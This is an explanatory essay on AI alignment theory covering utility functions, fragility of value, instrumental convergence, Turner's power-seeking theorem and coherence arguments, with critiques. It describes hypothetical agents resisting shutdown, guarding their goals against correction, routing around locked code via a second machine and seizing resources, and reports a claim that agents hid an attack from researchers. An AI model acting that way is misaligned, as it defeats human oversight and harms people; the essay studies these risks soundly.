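Each unit adds 0.999 if the agent spends it on the first end, $x$, and 0.001 if it spends it on the second, $y$, however much $x$ already has. The agent therefore spends all 100 units on $x$ and nothing on $y$. It would do the same if the weights were 0.501 and 0.499.

Now suppose the weights are the same but the utility function is logarithmic:

$$u = 0.999\ln x + 0.001\ln y$$

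Here, a little more of either end is worth less the more of it there already is. A small extra amount adds utility at a rate of $0.999/x$ for the first end and $0.001/y$ for the second, and the agent does best when the two rates are equal:

$$\frac{0.999}{x} = \frac{0.001}{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The solution is $x = 99.9$ and $y = 0.1$. The second end always gets something, because the benefit of giving it a little more grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero. So the allocation depends on the shape of the utility function as well as the weights.

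The logarithmic agent is still a maximiser, and it never has enough of anything. Many human wants are more like a capped function. If the first end stopped mattering after 50 units and the second kept its linear weight of 0.001, the agent would spend the remaining 50 units on the second end, because spending them on the first would add no value.

Changing the shape of a utility function does not make an agent value something the function leaves out. An agent with $u = \ln x$ spends all 100 units on $x$, just as an agent with $u = x$ does. A paperclip maker with a logarithmic utility function would still turn cities into paperclips, and would differ from the ordinary paperclip maker only in being more cautious when it faced risks. If its utility were the logarithm of one plus the number of paperclips, a guaranteed million paperclips would have a utility of about 13.8, while a 1% chance of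 200 million would have an expected utility of only about 0.19. It would therefore refuse the gamble that the ordinary paperclip maker accepts.

### Sympathy, shame and distance

Most people have some direct concern for others. *Rationality Reading Group*, a guide to Yudkowsky's essays, summarises his view that we predict other people by putting ourselves in their place, and that some of our desire to help relatives, friends and allies takes the form of sympathy, or feeling what we think they feel. A maximiser could instead predict people by modelling them from the outside as complicated systems, as an engineer models a bridge.

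Selection favoured this concern because helping children and close relatives spreads shared genes, and helping people who return favours brings benefits later. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that selfishness also comes from selection. Because selection acts mainly on individuals, people have goals centred on themselves, and a machine would have such goals only if something added them. If someone asked a machine devoted to human welfare about its own welfare, it might answer, "The welfare of what?" It would protect itself only to serve its work. Yudkowsky compared this to his attitude to his computer, which he needed for many of his plans but did not value for its own sake.

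So an indifferent machine need not be selfish or cruel. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI that starts running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. This AI is an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad," rather than a fanatic who has weighed traffic against human life.

Selection does not always favour selfishness. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what we can learn about advanced AI from natural selection, compares that process with domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour gentle ones. Developers who decide which programs to keep may have similar control.

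People also follow norms, and many feel ashamed when they break one, even if nobody else knows. Shame therefore makes them behave as if someone were always watching, which makes sense for a species that lived in groups whose members remembered who had cheated. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton studied a strategy called Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It succeeds only if some of the other players also respond to how others treat them. A maximiser with no sense of shame would treat disapproval as one more disadvantage to weigh, and would break a promise whenever it expected to gain more by breaking it than by keeping it.

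Finally, most people care more about this year than about the next million years, and more about their own town than about a distant one. Yudkowsky's explanation is that early brains could use only short-term desires. The paperclip maker in Bostrom's example values a paperclip equally wherever and whenever it exists, which gives it a use for other planets. But an agent can also have a single goal that is limited in time and place. A machine whose only goal is to maximise one factory's output by Friday would be just as indifferent to people, but would have much less reason to leave the factory.

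### Complexity and fragility of value

If human ends are many and have no common source except evolution and culture, they may be very hard to describe to a machine. The Alignment Forum's page *Complexity of value* expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a complete description of something. It claims that no short program would fully describe everything people care about. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Few of these seem easy to define in code, even one at a time.

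Arbital's entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, explains why this goes beyond the orthogonality thesis. Even if paperclip maximisers are possible, building a machine that does the right thing might be easy if "the right thing" were hardly more complicated than "make diamonds". The complexity claim is that the right thing is much more complicated than that. The entry acknowledges that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes something valuable. A philosopher who thinks only pleasure matters, for example, could say most of Frankena's list is unnecessary.

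Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which can make any outcome happen if its user can specify it exactly. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and a gas explosion throws her body into the air. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and is extremely unlikely to do anything that leads someone to press the button. But a falling beam that kills the user before he can reach the button also satisfies this condition. A human rescuer would not need to be told that the mother should come out alive, because he already shares most of the values that the wish leaves out.

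The *fragility* of value is the further claim that losing even one part of what people value can make the result nearly worthless. The Alignment Forum's page compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% like their friend. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined three minds that each have almost all human values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy them.

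The spending example helps show when omissions are this serious. Suppose a person has the utility function $0.5\ln x + 0.5\ln y$, and a machine whose objective includes only $x$ spends 100 units on that person's behalf. The machine spends everything on $x$. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the person would prefer just one unit of each, even with a hundredth as much $x$. If the person's utility function were $0.5x + 0.5y$, the machine's choice would be as good as any other, because the extra $x$ would fully make up for the missing $y$. So value is fragile if people's ends can't replace one another, and having many ends is not enough. Yudkowsky's example of discoveries that nobody experiences is convincing because no number of discoveries seems to make up for the missing experience.

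Yudkowsky expected some readers to find this narrow-minded, since a galaxy of strange beings with their own interests might be wonderful even if they shared none of ours. He answered that he would welcome such a galaxy, but that the wish for it is a human value. A machine without this value would have no reason to create anything strange and wonderful, and the future would probably be dull.

He gave much the same answer to people who think that any successful mind would get bored. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try several, then keep playing the one that pays best. An efficient maximiser would explore for as long as it expected to learn something useful, but it would not seek novelty for its own sake. In replies to *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the LessWrong announcement of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper of that name, one reader objected that learning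 how to expand through a galaxy would take so long that even purely instrumental boredom need not lead to a boring future. The reader may be right about how long the exploring would last, but variety would not make the machine's activities valuable to people, since it could keep finding new ways to mine asteroids for paperclips.

Another criticism quoted there is that nobody seriously thinks a simple goal would be enough. According to this critic, even the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to keep people happy, had something complex in mind and explained it badly. This seems a fair defence of Hibbard, but the machine would still pursue the goal it had, even if he had meant something else.

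A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky's three minds each lack a whole value. A machine that learned human values imperfectly might instead have a slightly wrong idea of boredom, and it is much less clear that this would ruin everything. Yudkowsky himself wrote that not every such loss would destroy all value. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he called any short list "a fool's errand". He wrote that if aliens had evolved just these few things, we might even want to be friends with them. If so, some mistakes are much worse than others, and people could get a great deal wrong without losing everything.

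In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a shortened version of the paper, Yudkowsky said the problem could be solved, though not simply, and recommended that machines learn human values in detail and inherit them. The complexity of human values is mainly an obstacle for someone who has to write them down. It matters less if a machine can learn them from people, but the machine would also have to adopt what it learned as its own goal.

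### Ruthless people, simple organisms and firms

Some people are a little like maximisers in that they seem to feel almost no sympathy or shame. Some of them are highly intelligent, which is evidence that intelligence does not by itself produce concern for others, even in a human brain. But a lack of sympathy does not make a person a maximiser. A ruthless businessman usually also wants comfort, admiration and perhaps revenge. He gets tired, needs other people, and will die within a few decades. He is also selfish, which the paperclip maker is not.

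Simple organisms come closer to having one end. In 2001, Yudkowsky described a single-celled blob that does best at 80 degrees and has a chemical quirk that turns it away from anything hotter than 83. The blob has only this quirk and no goal of being at 80, so it will sit in water at 82 degrees, even though it looks as if it is trying to stay cool. A reader of a later essay on paperclip maximisers suggested weeds, tumours and internet memes as further examples. These all spread without regard for anything else, so indifferent growth doesn't require intelligence. But they do not compare plans. A tumour often kills the patient and dies too, which an agent trying to maximise the number of tumour cells would try to avoid.

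The essay that reader was discussing, Jessica Taylor's *Non superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* (2023), is mostly about institutions. Companies pursue profit, sports leagues reward winning, and Bitcoin pays people to solve puzzles that have little value in themselves. Taylor argues that a single measure helps large groups coordinate and make consistent decisions. Their members are human-like agents with many ends, yet together they can behave somewhat like a maximiser. The resemblance is only partial, because the law limits what companies may do for profit. However, the reader who suggested weeds and tumours pointed out that lobbying can help companies bend the law in their favour.

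These institutions often benefit people who do not care about their goals. Number theorists, for example, pursue results that are rarely of direct use, but their work led to methods of encryption. Taylor uses a thought experiment by the blogger Mencius Moldbug to explain why. An alien called Fnargl comes to earth to collect as much gold as he can in a thousand years. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. He would do better to run an ordinary economy and tax it than to send everyone to the mines, because miners need food and tools that other people have to make. He would also want fair courts and predictable taxes, because people are more productive when they can plan ahead. Moldbug concluded that Fnargl's interests are surprisingly close to ours, a claim Taylor considers more speculative.

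Fnargl treats people well because he needs them to produce his gold. He can threaten them but not replace them, though he would have less reason to look after them as the thousand years came to an end. States that depend on taxes and companies that depend on workers are in a similar position. Taylor writes that a superintelligent machine could pursue its goal without human help and would have reason to limit what people could do, to stop them competing with it for resources. She sees worries about automation partly as worries that profit-seeking companies will stop needing people too.

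## 2008 to 2026: why an indifferent maximiser would take what people need

Unlike Fnargl, a machine that could do without human workers would have no need to look after them. It might still leave people alone if it had no use for anything they own. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that this is unlikely, because nearly every goal gives a capable machine a use for the same few things, including some that people need to live.

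### Means that suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper in March 2008, in a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumed nothing about its intelligence except that it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

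Better algorithms would improve every game the robot plays, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. Its makers could lock its code, but the lock would be an obstacle to better chess, so the robot might build a second machine to do the forbidden computing, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that instead. It also has a reason to be careful, because a botched change could alter its goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The robot would therefore try to work out exactly what its goal is and protect that goal from changes.

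A robot whose only goal is to play chess will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this. The robot will also try to get space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro said in a talk that such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

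Much depends on the exact goal. If the robot's goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won, it could add to the counter directly and never play chess again. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

Bostrom set out a similar list in 2012, under the name of the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He named five instrumental goals, and a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi shows how each one arises:

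- *Survival.* The machine can calculate more digits if it still exists next year. This need not mean protecting any particular computer, because a copy elsewhere would do just as well.
- *Keeping its final goal.* If someone gives it a different goal, it will probably calculate fewer digits.
- *Better thinking.* A cleverer machine will find faster methods. But thinking has costs, and an agent that can get reliable advice may not need to be clever. A young sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain.
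- *Better technology.* Faster chips produce more digits, as long as developing them doesn't cost more than it gains.
- *Resources.* More matter and energy mean more computers.

Bostrom argued that a machine with no rivals could always use more resources for computing, backups and defences, even though it would have no reason to seek wealth for status, as people often do. Getting more would take very little effort once the machine could build a probe that copies itself, because launching one probe could eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that guard it.

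Making the machine value the future less than the present might not stop this expansion. The resources gained by a probe launched 100 million years from now would be worth very little to it today, but so would the resources spent on the launch, because the machine discounts both by the same factor. Bostrom did expect an agent without efficient technology to find expansion not worth the resources, and an agent that started late might find that its rivals had already taken everything within reach.

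### Indifference is enough

People matter to the pi machine for two reasons. They might switch it off or build a rival, and their bodies and the things they live on are made of matter it could use. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An indifferent machine with enough power could act on either fact without any hostility towards people.

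In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects much of the wider argument about AI and power, but finds it plausible that an indifferent maximiser would take what people need. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning.

Thorstad describes a model from 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that makes the point precisely. In its simplest version, the universe consists of regions that each contain the same number of bits. An unspent bit has the value 1, a spent bit has the value 0, and a disordered bit has the value X. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It gives each region a weight and tries to make the weighted number of 1s as large as possible:

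$$U = \sum_r w_r \times (\text{number of 1s in region } r)$$

Suppose the region with the agent's factories has a weight of 1 and the region where people live has a weight of 0. The agent loses nothing by burning a bit in the human region, and doing so lets it restore a spent bit in the factories, so it burns every human bit it can use. If the human region has a weight of 0.2, the agent loses 0.2 and gains 1 with each bit it burns there, so it still does it. It stops only when the factories have no spent bits left to restore. If the human region has a weight above 1, the agent gains by moving energy towards people instead.

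So a small amount of concern for people does not protect them from this agent while it has a better use for what they have. This result depends on the agent's linear utility function. With a logarithmic function, as in the earlier spending example, the agent would leave something in every region with a positive weight, but a region with a weight of zero would be no better off.

A large weight would not make the agent leave people alone either. It would fill their region with 1s and burn whatever it could not use that way, which might not be what people wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it very unlikely that the agent's preferred arrangement would suit people, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad objects that their theorems do not support this conclusion, and he is right that it is a separate claim about what the agent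 values.

An indifferent machine might behave well for a long time. Bostrom allowed that people might arrange things so that the best way to calculate digits of pi was to promote human welfare. But if circumstances changed so that the machine expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal was the same.

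### A target of 1,000 paperclips

One precaution is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if it makes exactly 1,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has made exactly 1,000.

The machine makes 1,000 paperclips and estimates a 0.999 probability that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or a paperclip may be faulty. Checking again with better instruments would raise this to 0.9999, while stopping would gain nothing, so a maximiser checks. The next check might raise the probability to 0.99999. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the machine can always use more resources for instruments, guards and spare factories. Bostrom gave a similar example of a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips.

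This argument assumes that effort doesn't reduce the machine's utility. If each check subtracted 0.0001 from its utility, only the first would be worth doing, and the machine would stop there. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* observes that an AI whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would have limited growth and power. But the penalty has to cover the right things. If it covered only electricity use, a step that took little electricity and ruined a town would barely reduce the machine's utility.

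The argument also assumes no limit on the means the machine can consider. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critique of Omohundro, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. With more computing power the program would search more chess positions, but none of them contains an off switch, so it could not form a plan to protect itself. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's robot is different because it can predict what would happen if someone turned it off and can act to stop them. To have a drive to survive, a machine needs a broad model of the world and a broad choice of actions as well as a goal, and its designers decide whether to give it these.

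Finally, the machine has to be a maximiser. A machine that accepted 0.999 as good enough would stop there, though it is disputed whether a capable machine would stay like that.

### A theorem about optimal policies

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove something similar. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount rate $\gamma$ for every step the agent has to wait. An agent with $\gamma$ close to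 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many things it might want:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent is perfectly patient, a state from which it can move straight to either of two dead ends has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards averages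 2/3. With three dead ends, the power is 3/4.

A small example illustrates the theorem. An agent can go left to end state A, or right to a junction where it can choose end state B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. A perfectly patient agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

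There are infinitely many reward functions, so saying what "most" of them favour requires a way of counting. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. The highest reward, 4, is at A in 6 of these and at B, C or D in the other 18, so 18 of the 24 favour going right. In the paper, "most" means that, whatever the original rewards are, at least as many arrangements favour one option as favour the other.

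The theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes can be fitted inside a larger set by relabelling the states. If the two sets also don't overlap with the remaining outcomes, perfectly patient optimal agents tend to end up in the larger one. So if shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, and several other lasting outcomes are available, avoiding shutdown is optimal for such an agent under most reward functions. In one Pac-Man position, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but thousands of lasting outcomes remain possible if he goes another way. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, an optimal player stays alive.

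Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. It covers optimal policies in finite environments, and the policies that systems learn for complicated tasks are rarely optimal. It concerns where an agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to stay in one spot may still pass through it. They conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense tend to take power from other agents.

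Seeking power isn't always optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time. This is possible because power measures how good the best available outcome is on average, not how often an action is best.

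### What random desires favour

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. Having resources may be useful to a machine even if pursuing them would not be rational. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he won't try to become one, because he might fail and because he values the time it would take more than the money.

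Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were random. He represents her desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world could be, and he spreads probabilities over all such functions. If Sia has $n$ options, he calls one of them "convergent" if she has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. This is a low bar, since with four options, one that she has a 30% chance of choosing would qualify.

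He finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. A simple calculation shows why an agent with random desires might avoid chance. Suppose she can have A for certain, B for certain, or an even gamble between C and D, and her desire for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The gamble is worth the average of her desires for C and D, and an average is less often close to 0 or 1 than a single number is. The gamble is therefore the best option about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

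Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cleverness, technology or resources. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would make that person wait longer. Even the bias towards having more choices is uncertain in practice. Answering comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that more choices later also make the future less predictable, so two of the biases he describes favour opposite choices, and he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

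Gallow's argument is persuasive for agents whose desires are random in his sense, but a paperclip maximiser's desires are not. In his model, how much Sia wants one possible world is no guide to how much she wants a similar one. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate a world with 1,001. A paperclip maximiser always prefers more, and paperclips are made of matter, so the case that it would seek resources is much stronger. It also has none of the competing desires that keep Gallow from chasing a fortune, because it would give up a plan only for one that made more paperclips. Gallow told critics that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that anyone who objected to his spread of desires should say what to use instead. People who expect machines to maximise something could propose a spread dominated by goals of that kind, but they would then need evidence that people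 will build machines with those goals.

The different findings about survival may also come from how each model treats the future. In the simplest cases in Turner's model, shutdown is one end state among many. But if Sia dies, the world can still turn out in countless ways, and she may want some of them very much. For example, a chess robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, but a paperclip maker might accept shutdown if a more efficient machine would take over its factory.

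### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Bostrom and Gallow both expect a rational agent to protect its goal, but for different reasons. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this. It requires agents to take the means to the ends they have. Once an agent gives up the goal of making paperclips, it no longer has that end, so it is not failing to take the means to it.

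On this view, an agent that drifts away from paperclips isn't necessarily irrational, and neither is the madman who gives up his plan for a nuclear war. But a maximiser picks the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, and letting its goal change is one of the actions it compares. It will refuse to let the goal change if it still has that goal when it chooses and expects the change to lead to fewer paperclips. Southan and colleagues may therefore have shown that goal preservation comes from being a maximiser and that rationality doesn't require it.

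*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related problem with Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paper tests accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous form of convergence. For a paperclip maximiser, promoting the goal means increasing the expected number of paperclips, because that is how it ranks every action. The problem is more serious for a claim about intelligent agents in general, since many of them may not rank actions this way.

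### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that theorems about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown fall far short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. An agent might find power useful for its goals without pursuing it, or pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths such as seizing control of the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law.

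Thorstad also objects that the models assume a machine wise enough to defeat humanity would foolishly ignore every reason not to. This resembles Müller and Cannon's complaint about the Go program, and one could again reply that a machine can understand those reasons without being moved by them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this about future machines, but insists that they have to make the argument. He notes that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should assume that a superintelligent one would fail to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong.

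Thorstad's best objection is that the theorems don't account for designers' choices. Turner and colleagues show that reshuffling a desirable reward function produces many undesirable ones, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a designer could give the human region a high weight. Turner and colleagues had conceded that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but added that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad would say that the real argument has to be about how hard this is.

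As a simple fix, Thorstad suggests that the machine multiply an act's utility by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic. A plan to make a million paperclips with a 1% chance of passing this test would count as 10,000 and lose to a safe plan to make 20,000. But a plan to make a trillion with the same 1% chance would still win. Thorstad also suggests ignoring any act whose probability of passing is below a threshold, which would rule out the larger plan too. Both methods depend on accurate estimates, and a maximiser would have reason to look for plans that people would wrongly approve.

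Most of these objections concern whether people will build machines indifferent and single-minded enough to do enormous harm. They are much weaker against the claim that such a machine would be dangerous if it existed and had the power. The bank robbery example even supports that claim, because Thorstad is stopped by concerns that an indifferent maximiser lacks.

### Rationality, goals and surroundings

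The example with four end states can help separate the effect of rationality in Turner's theorem from the effects of the goals and the environment. An optimal agent goes right three times in four, while an agent choosing at random would go right half the time, so optimal choice makes a difference. But optimal choice alone doesn't favour going right. If three end states were on the left and one on the right, the same agent would go left three times in four.

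Which goals the agent is likely to have matters just as much. Suppose A is the state in which the machine lets people turn it off, and the designers raise A's reward to a random number between 0 and 2, while the others still range from 0 to 1. A is then the best state 62.5% of the time, so going right is optimal only 37.5% of the time. If the designers could reliably make A the best, the agent would never go right.

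A rational AI chooses actions that serve its goal, but the bias towards power comes from an environment with more ways to stay active than to shut down, together with a spread of possible goals with none favoured. A paperclip maximiser has one fixed goal, so whether it would take what people need depends on whether doing so would gain more paperclips than it would lose. Human resistance might not reduce that gain much, since Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, expect that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the much more intelligent one will typically succeed.

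Many people now hear this argument without its conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, gave a version of it to the *Atlantic* in September 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent AI would decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But he thought the main concern of present systems was "to achieve whatever goal you give them". In his view, even without a bad actor, an AI might derive subgoals that made it want to get rid of people, and a much smarter AI would often take control because that is how to get things done.

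The carbon dioxide example doesn't need instrumental convergence, because people produce carbon dioxide and removing them would serve the stated goal directly. Hinton's remark about taking control is closer to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, but goes well beyond what Turner and colleagues proved. Their theorem concerns perfectly optimal agents and doesn't model people. It shows that most arrangements of rewards favour larger sets of outcomes, whereas Hinton was predicting what real systems would do with goals that people had chosen for them. As evidence, he pointed to OpenAI's agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He said they had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide what they did from researchers.

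## 2008 to 2024: whether a rational agent must maximise anything

The arguments about resources and survival are strongest for a maximiser, so how well they apply to capable machines depends on whether those machines will be maximisers. Omohundro thought they would tend to become maximisers however people built them, because any other way of choosing exposes an agent to avoidable losses. He relied on a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

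### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to various outcomes with given probabilities, and a guaranteed outcome counts as one too. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the four conditions, or axioms, that the agent's preferences have to meet:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or likes them equally.
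- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough.

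An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they match the ranking of lotteries by expected utility under some utility function.

The earlier example of the walker and the umbrella shows where the numbers come from. The walker likes staying dry with free hands best and getting soaked least, so we can give these outcomes utilities of 10 and 0. To find the utility of staying dry with an umbrella, we offer the walker a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and raise the chance of the best until the walker likes the gamble as much as carrying the umbrella. If that chance is 60%, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6. As long as the walker's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can also use these numbers to predict the walker's choices between more complicated gambles.

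So the utility function describes preferences the agent already has, and the walker doesn't have to calculate anything. An agent that meets the conditions chooses as a maximiser would, but no such function exists for an agent that violates them.

### The money pump

Thornley points out that the theorem is not about losing anything. It can predict how machines will behave only if they meet its four conditions, and the usual reason to think they will is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap anything it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units, and a trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent pays for all three swaps, so it has A again and only 97 units. After 33 rounds of these three swaps, it has A and 1 unit.

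Nobody can do this to an agent with a consistent ranking of A, B and C. Each swap it pays for moves it up the ranking, so it can never get back to the option it started with.

In 2007, Omohundro claimed to derive the whole theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". *The Basic AI Drives* claims that AI systems will want to be rational and will therefore turn their goals into utility functions. Yudkowsky later added that if people could spot a money pump that worked on a superintelligent machine, the machine could presumably spot it too and protect itself.

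Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second is that very capable AI will not be open to such trades, because developers will work hard to make it competent and an exploitable system is less competent. If both are true, very capable AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not its code contains a utility function. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this helps us predict what the AI will do. The argument doesn't strictly need this premise, but the conclusion would have little point without it.

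### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already cast doubt on that third premise in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent at all, let $h$ be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let $a$ be an action it could take next. Then define this utility function:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

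The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. So every agent is a perfect maximiser of some utility function. This is true even of the victim of the money pump, which scores 3 on every lap and would score less if it refused to trade.

Shah gives three more examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose action after each possible history was picked at random. All three maximise a utility function in this sense, but none seems to be pursuing anything, and none would seize a steelworks except by accident. It is also hard to say how anyone could exploit them, since they don't seem to want anything they could lose.

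The trick works because the utility function covers whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depended only on the state of the world at one moment, the victim of the money pump would have to prefer A with 97 units to A with 100, so it couldn't be a maximiser if it also liked having more money. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be only about the world at one moment. Human preferences often aren't. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what happened earlier as well as how things end up.

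### Replies to Shah

Few defenders dispute the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply from 2019, calls the argument technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A commenter on Shah's post argued that an agent with a random action for every history would need a table larger than the physical universe. With only two actions per step, 300 steps produce $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible sequences of actions. Machines that people can build must therefore follow a more compact rule, such as pursuing a goal. However, twitching is also a compact rule, since it needs only a random number generator connected to some motors, and simplicity rules out only one of Shah's three agents.

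Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards pursuing goals consistently. A machine with weak and conflicting goals will keep undermining its own efforts, which gives it a reason to resolve the conflicts. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, also finds some pressure towards coherence, but accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

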